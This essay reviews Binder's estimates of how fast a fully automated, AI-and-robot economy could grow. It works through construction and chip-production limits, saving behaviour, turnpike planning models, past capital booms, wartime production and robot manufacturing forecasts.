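The evidence is strongest for the limit on concrete. Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction between cement and water, and usually needs about a month to reach full strength. But it can carry some weight much earlier, and builders can cast parts in advance or use steel instead. Furnace linings need to be heated slowly, over days or weeks, because trapped moisture can crack them. These limits account for only weeks of a project.

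The time to process a chip is also well established, but the cut from 90 days to 30 is an assumption. It may be achievable, because wafers spend part of the 90 days waiting for busy machines, and fabs already let urgent batches skip the queue. But rushing every batch would require spare machines, so a fab would need more capital for the same output. That would make chips more expensive, and Binder's calculation does not appear to include the extra cost.

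The weakest assumption is that AI could cut start-up times to about a third. Binder lists the gradual improvement of chip yields among the things nobody can eliminate, but little evidence shows how far AI could shorten it. Arizona's early yields suggest that copies of a proven plant can start well, but they don't show that a plant could reach full output three times as fast, particularly if its suppliers were also new.

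Using the fastest demonstrated construction times is also optimistic in one respect, because record-breaking projects usually get the best crews and the first deliveries of materials, which not every project can have. But people set all of these records without robots that could work through the night without tiring. The records therefore seem a reasonable rough guide to what an automated economy could do routinely once mature, but not to what it could do in its first year.

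Slower construction would reduce Binder's growth rate only moderately. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, growth before the extra mining and energy costs is 0.66 per year if factories take one year to build and equipment takes about five weeks on average. Growth falls to 0.59 if factories take two years, and to 0.58 if factories still take one year but equipment takes six months. Delays for machines can therefore matter as much as delays for buildings.

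## How long would today's economy take to reach its maximum growth rate?

Binder's main estimate of the Von Neumann growth rate, 0.59 per year, applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Today's economy is far from that mix. In the fastest-growing US economy, 62% of output would come from construction, machinery, primary metals, fabricated metals, motor vehicles and electronics, according to Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Those industries make up only 10% of output now. The United States produces mostly services and consumer goods. Restaurants and hospitals can't make turbines, so growth would start slowly even if robots could do every job tomorrow.

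### A simple model

Suppose investors set up a fully automated sector that makes its own factories and robots and reinvests everything it produces. Left alone, its capital K grows at a rate g. The rest of the economy produces Y a year, stays the same size, and gives the new sector a share f of its output each year in the form of machines and building work. The new sector's capital then grows by

dK/dt = gK + fY

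If it starts from nothing, after t years it has

K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If one unit of yearly output requires k units of capital, this happens when K = kY, which gives

t = ln(1 + gk/f)/g

In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder sets k at 3, roughly the present US figure. He treats 13% as an upper bound for f because private investors now put about that share of US output into physical capital, including houses. If g is 0.5, then gk/f is 11.5, and the first doubling takes ln(12.5)/0.5, or about five years.

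A much smaller share delays the first doubling surprisingly little. It takes 6.4 years if f is 6.5%, ten years if f is 1%, and 14.6 years if f is 0.1%. (Binder gives about twelve years for the last case, which fits a growth rate slightly above 0.6.) Halving f makes the new sector half as large at any date, and the sector makes up the difference in at most one doubling time, which is 1.4 years in this example. Halving g from 0.5 to 0.25 causes a longer delay, with the first doubling taking 7.6 years even if f is the full 13%.

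Two of these inputs are questionable, and correcting them changes the doubling time in opposite directions. A sector with a k of 3 produces only 0.33 units of output a year per unit of capital, so it could not grow at 0.5 a year even by reinvesting everything. It would need a k of 2 or less, and a k of 2 would shorten the first doubling to 4.3 years. But most investment today replaces worn-out capital, and the old economy would shrink if investors diverted all of it. If they could spare only 4% of output, the first doubling would take 6.5 years with a k of 2.

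### The turnpike theorem

The simple model treats all capital as interchangeable. Part 2 also contains a more detailed calculation, which uses 71 industries because the full set of 398 would take too long to solve. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. No industry can produce more than its capital allows, and the economy must cover supplies, repairs and household consumption before it can add any capital. Consumption and net exports stay at today's levels.

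Over a long enough period, the planner's choice of goal barely changes the best plan. Whether the planner wants as much electricity or as many shoes as possible, the best plan is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to power plants or shoe factories only near the end. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named this result the turnpike theorem in a 1958 book, where they compared the fastest-growing mix to a fast toll road with minor roads running alongside it. The minor roads may be quicker for a short trip, but on a long one the detour to the toll road always saves time. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) quotes the passage.

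Switching to the best mix of capital is eventually worthwhile because the switch causes a one-off loss, while faster growth compounds. In the earlier example with steel and machines, capital grows at 0.67 per year with the best mix and at 0.5 with a poor one. Suppose that switching to the best mix destroys half the capital, and that switching back at the end destroys half of what exists by then. The economy would still have as much capital after about eight years as if it had kept the poor mix, and seven times as much after twenty.

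For one standard class of planning problems, Trélat and Zuazua prove that the best path approaches the turnpike exponentially fast and leaves it only near the end. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* describes a similar pattern in von Neumann's own model, where the best path is the fastest-growing one after an initial transition. In the 1960s the economist Jinkichi Tsukui applied the turnpike theorem to Japan's input-output tables, and the Japanese government used the resulting model for planning.

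How long the initial transition lasts depends on the economy's starting mix, so Binder needs data on each industry as well as the theorem.

### How fast could electricity output double?

Industries grow at very different speeds during the transition, so the economy has no single doubling date. Binder uses the output of electricity and other utilities as the best single measure, because every industry needs energy. The table shows how many years this output takes to reach each multiple of today's level if new capital is productive immediately.

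| Output of utilities | Free labour, current plant use | Robots and computing, current plant use | Robots and computing, emergency plant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

With plants running day and night, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. At this model's maximum growth rate, a doubling takes about one year. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly the best mix of capital for growth.

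Emergency use probably helps at the start partly because existing power plants can produce more. US utilities run at 73% of capacity, according to the Federal Reserve data used in Part 1. They keep some of the rest for peak hours, but automated factories could use it at night.

Machinery and primary metals double within months in Binder's calculation, because the country makes so little of them. A small part of the economy's investment is enough to double an industry that accounts for 1% of output. Utilities take the longest to double of the industries that growth depends on. They are already a large part of the economy, so the planner has fewer resources to redirect to them, and each extra dollar of their output needs a lot of capital.

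The United States also has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in houses, shops and offices that a fast-growing economy would not build. Binder finds that scrapping some of this capital and using the parts elsewhere would speed up the transition by a few months at most, even if the planner recovered an unrealistically high share of its value. People still use most of these buildings, and a house has little value to a factory builder. Postponing purchases of cars and other durable goods would also have a negligible effect, because they make up less than 2% of consumption by Binder's estimate.

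Building delays matter far more. An average delay of six months raises the time to the first doubling from 2.4 years to 4.1, and a delay of one year raises it to 5.6. Each month of delay adds more than three months because the economy has to change its mix of capital in several rounds, and each round has to wait for the one before. It needs more machine tools before it can make much more machinery, and more machinery before it can build many more power plants. Binder also assumes that no projects are under way at the start, which makes the first round slower than it would really be.

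An average delay of six months, which corresponds to about a year of construction, is reasonable for solar farms but optimistic for gas plants. The calculation applies the same average delay to every industry, even though power plants determine the overall pace.

### How much would people save?

In the calculation without delays, investment exceeds 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, because consumption doesn't rise. Binder accepts that no real economy would hold consumption down for that long.

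The standard economic theory of how much to save goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey. Suppose capital earns a return of r per year, so that a dollar invested today becomes e^(rt) dollars after t years. In an automated economy, r is the rate at which the economy would grow if everything were reinvested. People weigh this return against two reasons to consume now. They may care less about the future, or doubt that they will live to enjoy it, which lowers the value of future consumption by ρ (rho) per year. They also expect to be richer, and an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. If consumption grows at g per year, the value of an extra dollar falls by θg per year. Doubling a person's consumption halves that value if θ (theta) is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2.

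If r is greater than ρ + θg, people gain by consuming less now and investing more. This makes their consumption grow faster, which raises θg. They stop when the two sides are equal:

r = ρ + θg, so g = (r − ρ)/θ

The share of output they save, after replacing worn-out capital, is roughly g/r.

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this rule to growth rates that already account for building delays and more expensive mining and energy. Its results fit a θ of 1.5 and a ρ of 0.10.

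| Plant use | Growth if people reinvest everything | Growth under the Ramsey rule | Doubling time under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.45 per year | 0.23 per year | 3.0 years |
| Full production | 0.55 | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| Emergency | 0.59 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| 168 hours a week | 0.95 | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

At emergency use, people save a little over half of their output and growth is 38% a year. At current use, growth is 26% a year, just short of explosive.

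These results depend heavily on θ, which economists can't measure precisely. Binder cites a 2025 review that puts it between about 1 and 2, and a 2018 survey of more than 200 economists whose average answer was 1.35. Growth at emergency use would be 0.49 per year with a θ of 1, and about 0.245, or 28% a year, with a θ of 2. Plausible values of θ therefore fall on both sides of the threshold for explosive growth.

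The risk of catastrophe also reduces saving, because people have less reason to invest in a future they might not have. This raises their discount rate, ρ. With a θ of 1.5, growth at emergency use stays explosive until ρ reaches about 0.20. People with no other reason to discount the future would have to expect an 18% chance of catastrophe every year for ρ to be that high.

Part 2 caps the share of output that people save and keeps consumption from falling below today's level. It doesn't use the Ramsey rule, because Binder sees no good reason to trust any particular theory of saving in such an unusual economy. In the table, the number before the comma is how many years utilities take to double their output, and the number after it is how many they take to quadruple it. All figures assume emergency plant use.

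| Maximum saving | No delay | Average delay of six months | Average delay of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, 3.8 | 4.1, 6.0 | 5.6, 7.8 |
| 50% of output | 2.6, 4.5 | 4.3, 6.6 | 5.8, 8.4 |
| 30% of output | 3.8, 6.6 | 5.3, 8.5 | 6.7, over 10 |

Saving more than about 70% of output brings almost no benefit, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Capping saving at 50% hardly delays the first doubling either. The cap matters more later, when those industries could use the extra resources. With a six-month delay, the second doubling takes 2.3 years if people save half their output and 3.2 years if they save 30%.

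Those times correspond to growth of 35% and 24% a year, but growth averages only 17% and 14% a year over the first doubling. Measured by energy output, an economy could therefore automate every job and still take four or five years to reach explosive growth. At a saving rate of 30%, it might not reach it even then.

Current saving habits are a poor guide to these rates. As Binder points out, Americans would gain little from building more factories today, because nobody would be available to staff them. Full automation would make saving much more rewarding.

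Competition could push saving higher than the Ramsey rule implies. Part 1 gives the example of two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.80 per year. If one saves everything and the other saves half, the first produces more than twice as much after two years. A government that fears its rival could not ignore this, and firms competing for market share face similar pressure. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the reader who wondered who would buy all the cars got a similar answer: the people in control of AI might have arms races or try to remake the world. The first reader replied that these were special scenarios and not what would normally follow from economic growth. That is a fair objection to assuming that everyone reinvests nearly everything, but rivalry between a few large countries would be enough to keep investment high in much of the world economy.

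However, people might want to consume a lot more. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, even without new kinds of goods. Voters who had lost their jobs to robots would probably soon demand a share of the output, and most of them would spend it. A saving rate of 30–50% seems more likely than 70% unless governments are preparing for war.

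### Are the assumptions realistic?

Binder assumes a planner who knows every industry's needs years ahead and always finds the quickest feasible path, so the times in the table are the shortest possible under his other assumptions. Real investors would have to guess at those needs, using high prices for scarce machinery as a guide, and they might still hold back for fear that the boom will end, as gas turbine makers seem to be doing now. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, the MIT economist Caballero models an investment boom that depends on investors' beliefs. The economy settles at a higher level of capital if investors install enough before they correct those beliefs, but if the correction comes too early, the transition fails, even though the technology may be real. A crash like that could add years to Binder's timetable.

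The planner also starts with a mature automated economy. In the calculation, the number of robots grows from almost none to 20 million around the fourth year, which is broadly in line with what Epoch AI considers possible for robot makers. If each robot replaces four workers, 20 million could do the work of 80 million people. Until then, people would have to do much of the physical work. Binder expects that factories might employ more people during the early boom, and that physical goods would at first become more expensive as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and builders.

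Automation might also be incomplete. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, since everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could help. This assumes those people can learn the remaining tasks and move to where the work is. If the tasks need rare skills, the shortage would come much sooner. A few years of slow adoption would also lengthen the transition by more than half, since he estimates that it would otherwise take only four or five years. He calls such a delay "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive, which is true for predicting the calendar date.

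He simplifies by starting from today's mix of industries, which makes his estimate too slow. By the time full automation is possible, the economy will probably already have more robots, power plants and machine makers. The transition would also start further along in a country that already makes a lot of machinery and metal, such as China, than in the United States.

The assumption that new industries expand without trouble is probably the weakest. Machinery's share of output has to rise about sixteenfold, and the calculation includes no adjustment costs for doing this quickly. It also treats each of the 71 industries as if all its plants could make the same products. A maker of farm equipment can't easily switch to large transformers, which are already scarce. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* can reasonably leave order backlogs out of the maximum growth rate, but they matter during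 the transition, when the economy would not yet have enough transformer factories. The detailed calculation limits each industry to its existing capacity, but it doesn't capture shortages of particular products because it averages them with everything else the industry makes.

A first doubling in four to five years is therefore close to the best case. If delays average a year and people save 30% of output, the calculation gives 6.7 years, and two or three years of slow adoption would raise that to nine or ten. Energy output would then have grown by an average of only about 7–8% a year since full automation first became possible, though it would be growing much faster by the end.

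## How fast has physical capital grown in the past and in the AI build-out?

At Binder's main estimate of 0.59 per year, an automated economy's capital would grow by 80% a year. During East Asia's investment booms, capital grew by about 12% a year for two decades, and by up to 18% in a single year. Some industries have grown much faster, and a few have doubled their output every year in wartime.

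A country's capital stock can't jump the way an industry's yearly output can, because the stock includes everything people have built over decades. Private investment in Japan rose by 41% in 1960 and 37% in 1961, according to Japan's Ministry of Finance. Yet *The Growth Experience of Japan* (Inoue, 1995) estimates that the country's capital stock grew by only 11.8% a year in 1961–65. If investment equals 15% of the existing stock and 6% of the stock wears out each year, capital grows by 9% a year. A 41% rise in investment would then raise that growth rate only to about 15%.

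### The East Asian booms

South Korea's capital stock grew by an average of 13.2% a year between 1974 and 1979, and its fastest single year was 1978, at 17.1%. These figures come from FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea*, which reproduces yearly estimates from the Penn World Table, an international data set from the universities of Groningen and California, Davis. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum post about AI and growth, also gives a rate of about 13.2% a year for the peak of South Korea's boom, but cites no source.

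Singapore's capital grew slightly faster, by 17.9% in 1971, according to FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for Singapore*. In FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for China*, growth peaked at 16.1% in 1959, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country rapidly. Much of what people built was useless, the campaign led to a catastrophic famine, and by 1962 the capital stock was shrinking. China's fastest recent growth was 14.3%, in 2009.

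| | Fastest year | Fastest ten years | Fastest twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 17.1% (1978) | 12.2% a year (1986–96) | 11.8% a year (1976–96) |
| Singapore | 17.9% (1971) | 13.2% a year (1966–76) | 11.9% a year (1965–85) |
| China | 16.1% (1959) | 12.9% a year (2002–12) | 12.0% a year (1993–2013) |

Japan fits the same pattern. Inoue's figures show growth of 13.4% a year in 1966–70 and an average of 12% a year over the fifteen years to 1975, though they come from different accounts and are only roughly comparable.

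All of these numbers are uncertain. Statisticians have to estimate how much capital a country had at the start, and if they guess too low, later growth looks faster than it was. South Korea's stock hardly changes between 1953 and 1962 in the data, which may partly reflect poor early records. The stocks also include houses and offices, so they don't show how fast the stock of factories and power plants grew.

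Erdil and Besiroglu use China's record to argue that capital could grow fast enough for explosive growth. They cite sustained growth of about 10% a year and one-time growth of about 15%, and reason that the world would only have to double the 15% rate. They don't specify whether these figures are for capital or output. Ten per cent is the usual figure for China's output, but the distinction matters little here because China's capital grew at a similar rate, 10.3% a year, between 1978 and 2012.

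The choice of the best single year matters more, because growth that stays at 30% a year should be compared with the best sustained growth, which is about 12%. In continuously compounded terms, 30% is 2.3 times as fast as 12% and 1.9 times as fast as 15%. Both gaps are still much smaller than the tenfold gap between explosive growth and the world economy's recent growth.

Electricity may be a more useful comparison than total capital, since power plants determine the speed of the transition in Binder's model. The forum post reports that China's electricity production grew by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007, a rate that would double production in 5.2 years. Chinese power companies, with human workers and ordinary planning, were expanding about as fast as Binder's ideal planner, who takes 4.1–5.6 years with robots and average building delays of six months to a year. But the companies had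 an advantage because China already produced a lot of steel, cement and machinery.

### Why the booms slowed down

In 2023, capital grew by only 3.1% in South Korea and 7.2% in China. Japan's experience suggests that the booms ended for some reason other than a limit on how fast builders could work, so the record may not be good evidence of a physical limit.

In Inoue's figures, Japanese capital grew much faster than output, with output per unit of capital falling by about 39% between 1961 and 1975. Total hours worked rose by about 1% a year in the 1960s and then fell, so each worker had more and more equipment. Profits fell from 40% of the value of the capital stock in 1966–70 to 16% in 1991–93.

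Japan's capital grew by 10.9% a year in the early 1970s but by only 6.6% a year in the late 1970s. Inoue finds that slower investment explains most of the slowdown in Japan's output, and suspects that weaker demand was the cause. One explanation he cites is that fewer people were setting up new households. Whether the main cause was demand or falling returns, Japan could have built more than it did, since its construction firms and machine makers had surely not become less capable.

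Japan also could have invested more wisely. In the late 1960s, the capital of its farms, forests and fisheries grew by 12.1% a year while their output fell by 2.2% a year. The government kept food prices high, so farmers could profit from tractors and other equipment that added little to production. A planner who wanted the fastest possible growth would have put those resources into industries that make capital goods.

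### American aircraft in the Second World War

The United States made about 13,000 aircraft in 1940, fewer than half of them military. In 1944 it made more than 96,000 military planes, according to "The Production Record", a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Military production therefore roughly doubled each year, on average, for four years.

The factories grew quickly too. Another chapter, The Army Air Forces in World War II's *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, gives their floor space in millions of square feet:

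| Plants making | January 1939 | January 1940 | January 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 7.5 | 9.6 | 17.9 |
| Engines | 1.7 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Propellers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Total | 9.5 | 13.1 | 25.5 |

Total floor space grew by 39% in 1939 and by 94% in 1940, nearly doubling the industry's physical plant in a single year. British and French orders started the expansion well before the United States entered the war and, according to the official history, brought forward the peak of production by as much as a year. The necessary capacity was nearly complete by the end of 1942, but production didn't peak until 1944.

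Existing factories also contributed to the growth in aircraft production. Before the war, most aircraft plants ran little more than one shift and built each plane largely by hand, so they could make many more planes in the same space by adding shifts and adopting mass production. Carmakers also stopped making cars and converted their factories. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission attributes a major portion of aircraft production to the car industry and its suppliers. Because some of the new aircraft capacity came from converted car plants, the country's total capital grew much less than the aircraft industry's.

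The government paid almost 90% of the cost of expansion and conversion. It often built a plant, kept ownership and leased it to a manufacturer. It did this partly because private finance had failed in the summer of 1940. Congress had just cut the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12% of cost to 8%, and tax rules would have made companies spread the cost of a new plant over 16–20 years, even though the emergency might end much sooner. Manufacturers refused to sign contracts on these terms, and seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. Congress changed both the profit limit and the tax rules in October.

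In 1940, manufacturers feared owning surplus factories after the boom. Their fear held up one of the fastest industrial expansions in history for a whole summer, even though Europe was at war and the customer was the US government. Today's gas turbine makers are similarly cautious.

Aircraft manufacturers also faced physical shortages. Air Corps officers expected engines to be the main bottleneck, and about two-thirds of the industry's spending on expansion between September 1939 and July 1940 went to engine and propeller plants. Manufacturers also struggled with an early shortage of machine tools and worried about running out of aluminium, according to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020). Tools, dies and other production equipment cost more than the new buildings, and a shortage of machine tools could leave a finished factory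 empty. The army had to exempt many skilled technicians from the draft.

### What sudden demand does to production

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) collected several cases like this for Epoch AI to learn how quickly manufacturers could make robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. For each case, they compared production growth before and after a sudden rise in demand. A figure of 2 in the table means that production doubled each year.

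| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 |
| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 |

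In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable to robots, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4–2.2, excluding rubber, where the increase was much larger, and drones, where it was smaller. The drone figures are puzzling because the study also describes drone makers going from small workshops to producing more than 2 million a year. The growth factors may cover a wider category of drones than the ones these makers produce.

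The rubber industry grew fastest because it started from almost nothing, and even with government money and wartime urgency it took four years to build. Artillery shell production grew by only 70% a year, although shells are far simpler than aircraft and the United States and Europe badly wanted more of them. Those governments did not reorganise their whole economies around production the way the United States had in the 1940s.

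### Robots

Robot production is already growing quickly in some categories. The table gives Denain and Rivière's estimates for 2025 and the yearly production they think possible at the end of 2030 if demand rises massively at the end of 2027.

| | Production in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Plausible by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
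| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work, and it is easier to double production from a few hundred robots than from half a million. Four-legged robots are a better guide because customers use them for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers have also cut their prices to more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics. Robotic arms show how slowly a mature industry can grow when demand is steady. Most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

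Denain and Rivière first forecast humanoid production by applying the effect of past demand shocks to current trends. They assumed that production would reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, and that three years of faster growth would then bring it to 10–30 million a year. They lowered this to 5–10 million after looking at what robot makers would need, because much of 2028 would go into building factories and expanding the supply of parts. Even in the lower range, production would roughly triple or quadruple every year.

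Denain and Rivière estimate the factory space needed to make 10 million humanoids a year by starting from RoboFab, a plant where the American company Agility makes 150–500 humanoids a year and aims to make 10,000. They assume the plant could realistically make about 6,000, which is close to the number of cars produced by a car factory of the same size. At that rate, 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or some twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that about 40,000 workers could build these factories and 40,000–120,000 could run them.

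The staffing estimate looks low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and with the same number of workers per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take nearly 800,000 people. Larger factories would need fewer people per robot, but the estimate assumes a reduction that no humanoid maker has yet achieved. It also assumes that factories will produce at least twelve times as many robots per square foot as RoboFab does now. Both problems could delay the expansion, but they wouldn't necessarily stop it, since car companies employ far more people than this.

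Parts are the other constraint. Denain and Rivière compared the world's production of each part with the number a humanoid needs. The table shows how many humanoids a year each part's current production could support if robot makers bought all of it.

| Component | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
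| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Lead screws or ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that lowers the motor's speed and increases its force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy arm. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in the study needs six, so manufacturers could make at most 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about thirty times as many as in 2025, but the real limit is lower because other industries need reducers too. Cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that demand from robot makers would hardly affect the markets for them.

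Reducer factories don't need clean rooms, and their tolerances are in micrometres, whereas chipmakers work in nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could rise ten- to thirtyfold after a demand shock, though this second forecast is much less certain. The number of reducers per robot is also uncertain. It could triple if other companies copy the hands of Tesla's latest humanoid, which have about 50 motorised joints each, but warehouse robots may need only simple grippers.

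All of these forecasts assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build other robots, which they note would speed up production after the first few waves. Their numbers therefore apply best to the early transition, before robots do most of the work.

Even millions of humanoid robots would be a small part of the economy's capital. At Binder's price of $30,000 each, 10 million humanoids would cost $300 billion, or 0.3% of the value of US fixed assets. Robot production could therefore grow several-hundredfold while the total capital stock grew hardly any faster.

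### Chips and computing power

Much of the growth in computing comes from better chips, so it can't be compared directly with growth in buildings or machines. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing halves about every two and a half years, which means the same spending buys about 32% more computing each year. If the computing power available to AI doubled in a year, better hardware would account for about 40% of the growth in log terms, and extra spending for the other 60%.

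Extra spending on AI chips doesn't necessarily lead to more chip plants, at least at first, because AI companies can outbid phone makers for existing capacity. The Samsung engineer estimates that leading-edge capacity grows by about 14% a year. That is roughly as fast as China's total capital grew in 2009, and much slower than AI computing power would grow if it doubled every year.

TSMC's investment budget for 2026 is over 80% higher than its average yearly spending in the previous three years. Like Japanese investment in 1960, this budget is a yearly flow that adds to a large existing stock, so TSMC's capacity will grow by a much smaller percentage than its budget did, and only after the new plants open.

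How quickly AI could take over work depends on whether computing power grows faster than chip manufacturing capacity. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million human-equivalent AI workers, compared with a US labour force of 165 million. From that starting point, the number of AI workers would match the US labour force in nine months if computing power doubled every year, but in almost four years if it grew only as fast as leading-edge chip capacity. Better chips could therefore make AI workers plentiful well before the chip industry had grown much, but they would not do the same for the robots, power plants and buildings that those workers need.

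### Could an automated economy beat the records?

During the East Asian booms, capital grew much faster than labor. In Japan in the late 1960s, capital grew by 13.4% a year and hours worked by 1.1%, so investors had to find uses for about 12% more capital per hour of work every year. In a fully automated economy, AI and robots would do the work, so the supply of labor could grow along with the capital stock.

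People also do much of the work of making machines. The forum post uses medical MRI scanners as an example. They often cost more than $1 million, largely because their magnets require specialised equipment that manufacturers make in small numbers, using a lot of skilled labour for each unit. The author got the cost breakdown from an AI model and doesn't trust its exact figures. The general point is sound, though, and free skilled labour would make such equipment cheaper.

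In the growth equation, with depreciation of 6%, capital growth of 12% a year requires sA, the saving rate times the output-capital ratio, to be about 0.17, and growth of 30% requires 0.32. Erdil and Besiroglu note that some East Asian countries have saved 40% of their output. At that saving rate, the output-capital ratio would have to rise from 0.43 to 0.80 for capital growth to increase from 12% to 30%. So explosive growth would require automation to nearly double output per unit of capital from its level in the East Asian booms, which is within the range of Binder's free-labour estimates before accounting for building delays.

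Past growth rates are therefore lower bounds on what is possible, but countries achieved them with outside help. South Korea and Singapore could buy advanced machines abroad and copy foreign methods, which the world as a whole cannot do. China is better evidence because of its size. Its capital grew by 12.9% a year between 2002 and 2012, when the country was already one of the world's largest economies and made most of its own steel and cement. It still relied on foreign companies for many of its most advanced machines.

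Single industries had even more outside help. If an industry that makes 1% of all capital goods triples its output, the total rises by only 2%, and the rest of the economy can easily supply the extra steel and engineers. American aircraft makers drew on the car industry but still ran short of machine tools. If every industry doubled at once, none could take over another's factories.

The wartime cases rule out a strong version of the limit, in which complex production takes many years to expand no matter how much people spend. American manufacturers doubled their output of military aircraft every year and doubled their floor space in 1940, with human workers who had to learn new jobs as the factories went up.

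## How far could new designs and methods raise the limit?

American aircraft makers expanded so quickly in the 1940s partly because they changed their methods. The estimates of 0.59 to 0.68 per year are based on the methods of 2017. Binder himself calls these a poor fit for a robot economy, because firms designed them around human workers at human wages.

The best production method depends heavily on prices. Suppose a factory can produce a year's output with either $500,000 of machinery and two workers or $200,000 of machinery and six workers. A worker costs $60,000 a year, and machinery costs 12% of its price a year (5% interest and 7% wear). The first method costs $180,000 a year and the second $384,000, so the owner chooses the first. If robots did the work for 8% of the wage, as Binder estimates, and capital could earn 60% a year elsewhere rather than 5%, the first method would cost about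 $345,000 a year and the second only $163,000.

In the third part of his series, Binder estimates how much an automated economy would gain from changes like this. He considers only technology that exists now or that industry used in the past.

### Redesigning today's factories

Binder is most confident about removing things that exist only for human staff. He went through the input-output tables row by row and cut offices, shops, payroll services and the lunches mining companies buy for their crews. He also cut 10%, as a rough guess, from things that machines would still need in a simpler form, such as excavators with cabs or plants with locker rooms. These cuts raise growth from 0.68 to 0.88 per year, with the largest savings coming from office space. This seems sound, because an AI accountant doesn't need a desk, and the calculation already includes the cost of the server it runs on.

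Bringing average plants closer to the best ones adds less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets 40–50% more output from its inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes about a third of this gap to management, research, computing and education, which AI could supply everywhere, and the rest to things like location and errors in the data. Closing the part AI could address would yield a gain of roughly 12–15%. He assumes that half of this gain saves only labour, which hardly matters when robots are cheap.

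Building less durable equipment could raise the limit further. Suppose a factory building lasts 30 years and a cheaper one lasts five, and both are equally useful while they stand. At an interest rate of 5%, the durable building's output is worth 3.5 times as much as the cheaper one's. At 60%, it is worth only 5% more, so the cheaper building is the better choice even if it costs just a tenth less.

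Physical requirements limit how much cheaper equipment and structures can get, since foundations still have to bear their load and cables still have to carry their current. Binder set a limit on the savings for each type of capital and found that reaching those limits would raise growth from 0.68 to a little under 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from structures. But the limits are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. Binder thinks a 10% cut in all capital costs is probably a conservative assumption but isn't sure that the larger cuts are achievable.

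The last change is to use more robot labour with each machine, as in the imaginary factory. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can do this. At an elasticity of 0.5, which is typical of estimates for manufacturing plants, firms use only 28% as much machinery per worker if labour becomes 92% cheaper relative to machines. In Binder's calculation, half of all industries cut the machinery they use per unit of output by more than 50%.

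This is a very large extrapolation, because the estimates come from small differences in wages and can't show what firms would do if labour became almost free. More workers can replace a conveyor belt, but they can't make a blast furnace smaller. Binder says his figures for this change shouldn't be taken too seriously.

### Borrowing methods from the past

Factories once used much less capital per unit of output, which is better evidence than an extrapolation. Binder's free-labour growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because capital per unit of output has risen. In his example, a 1947 steel mill might employ fifty workers where a 2017 mill employs five, but use less capital per tonne of steel. If robots are cheap enough, it would be better to copy the 1947 mill.

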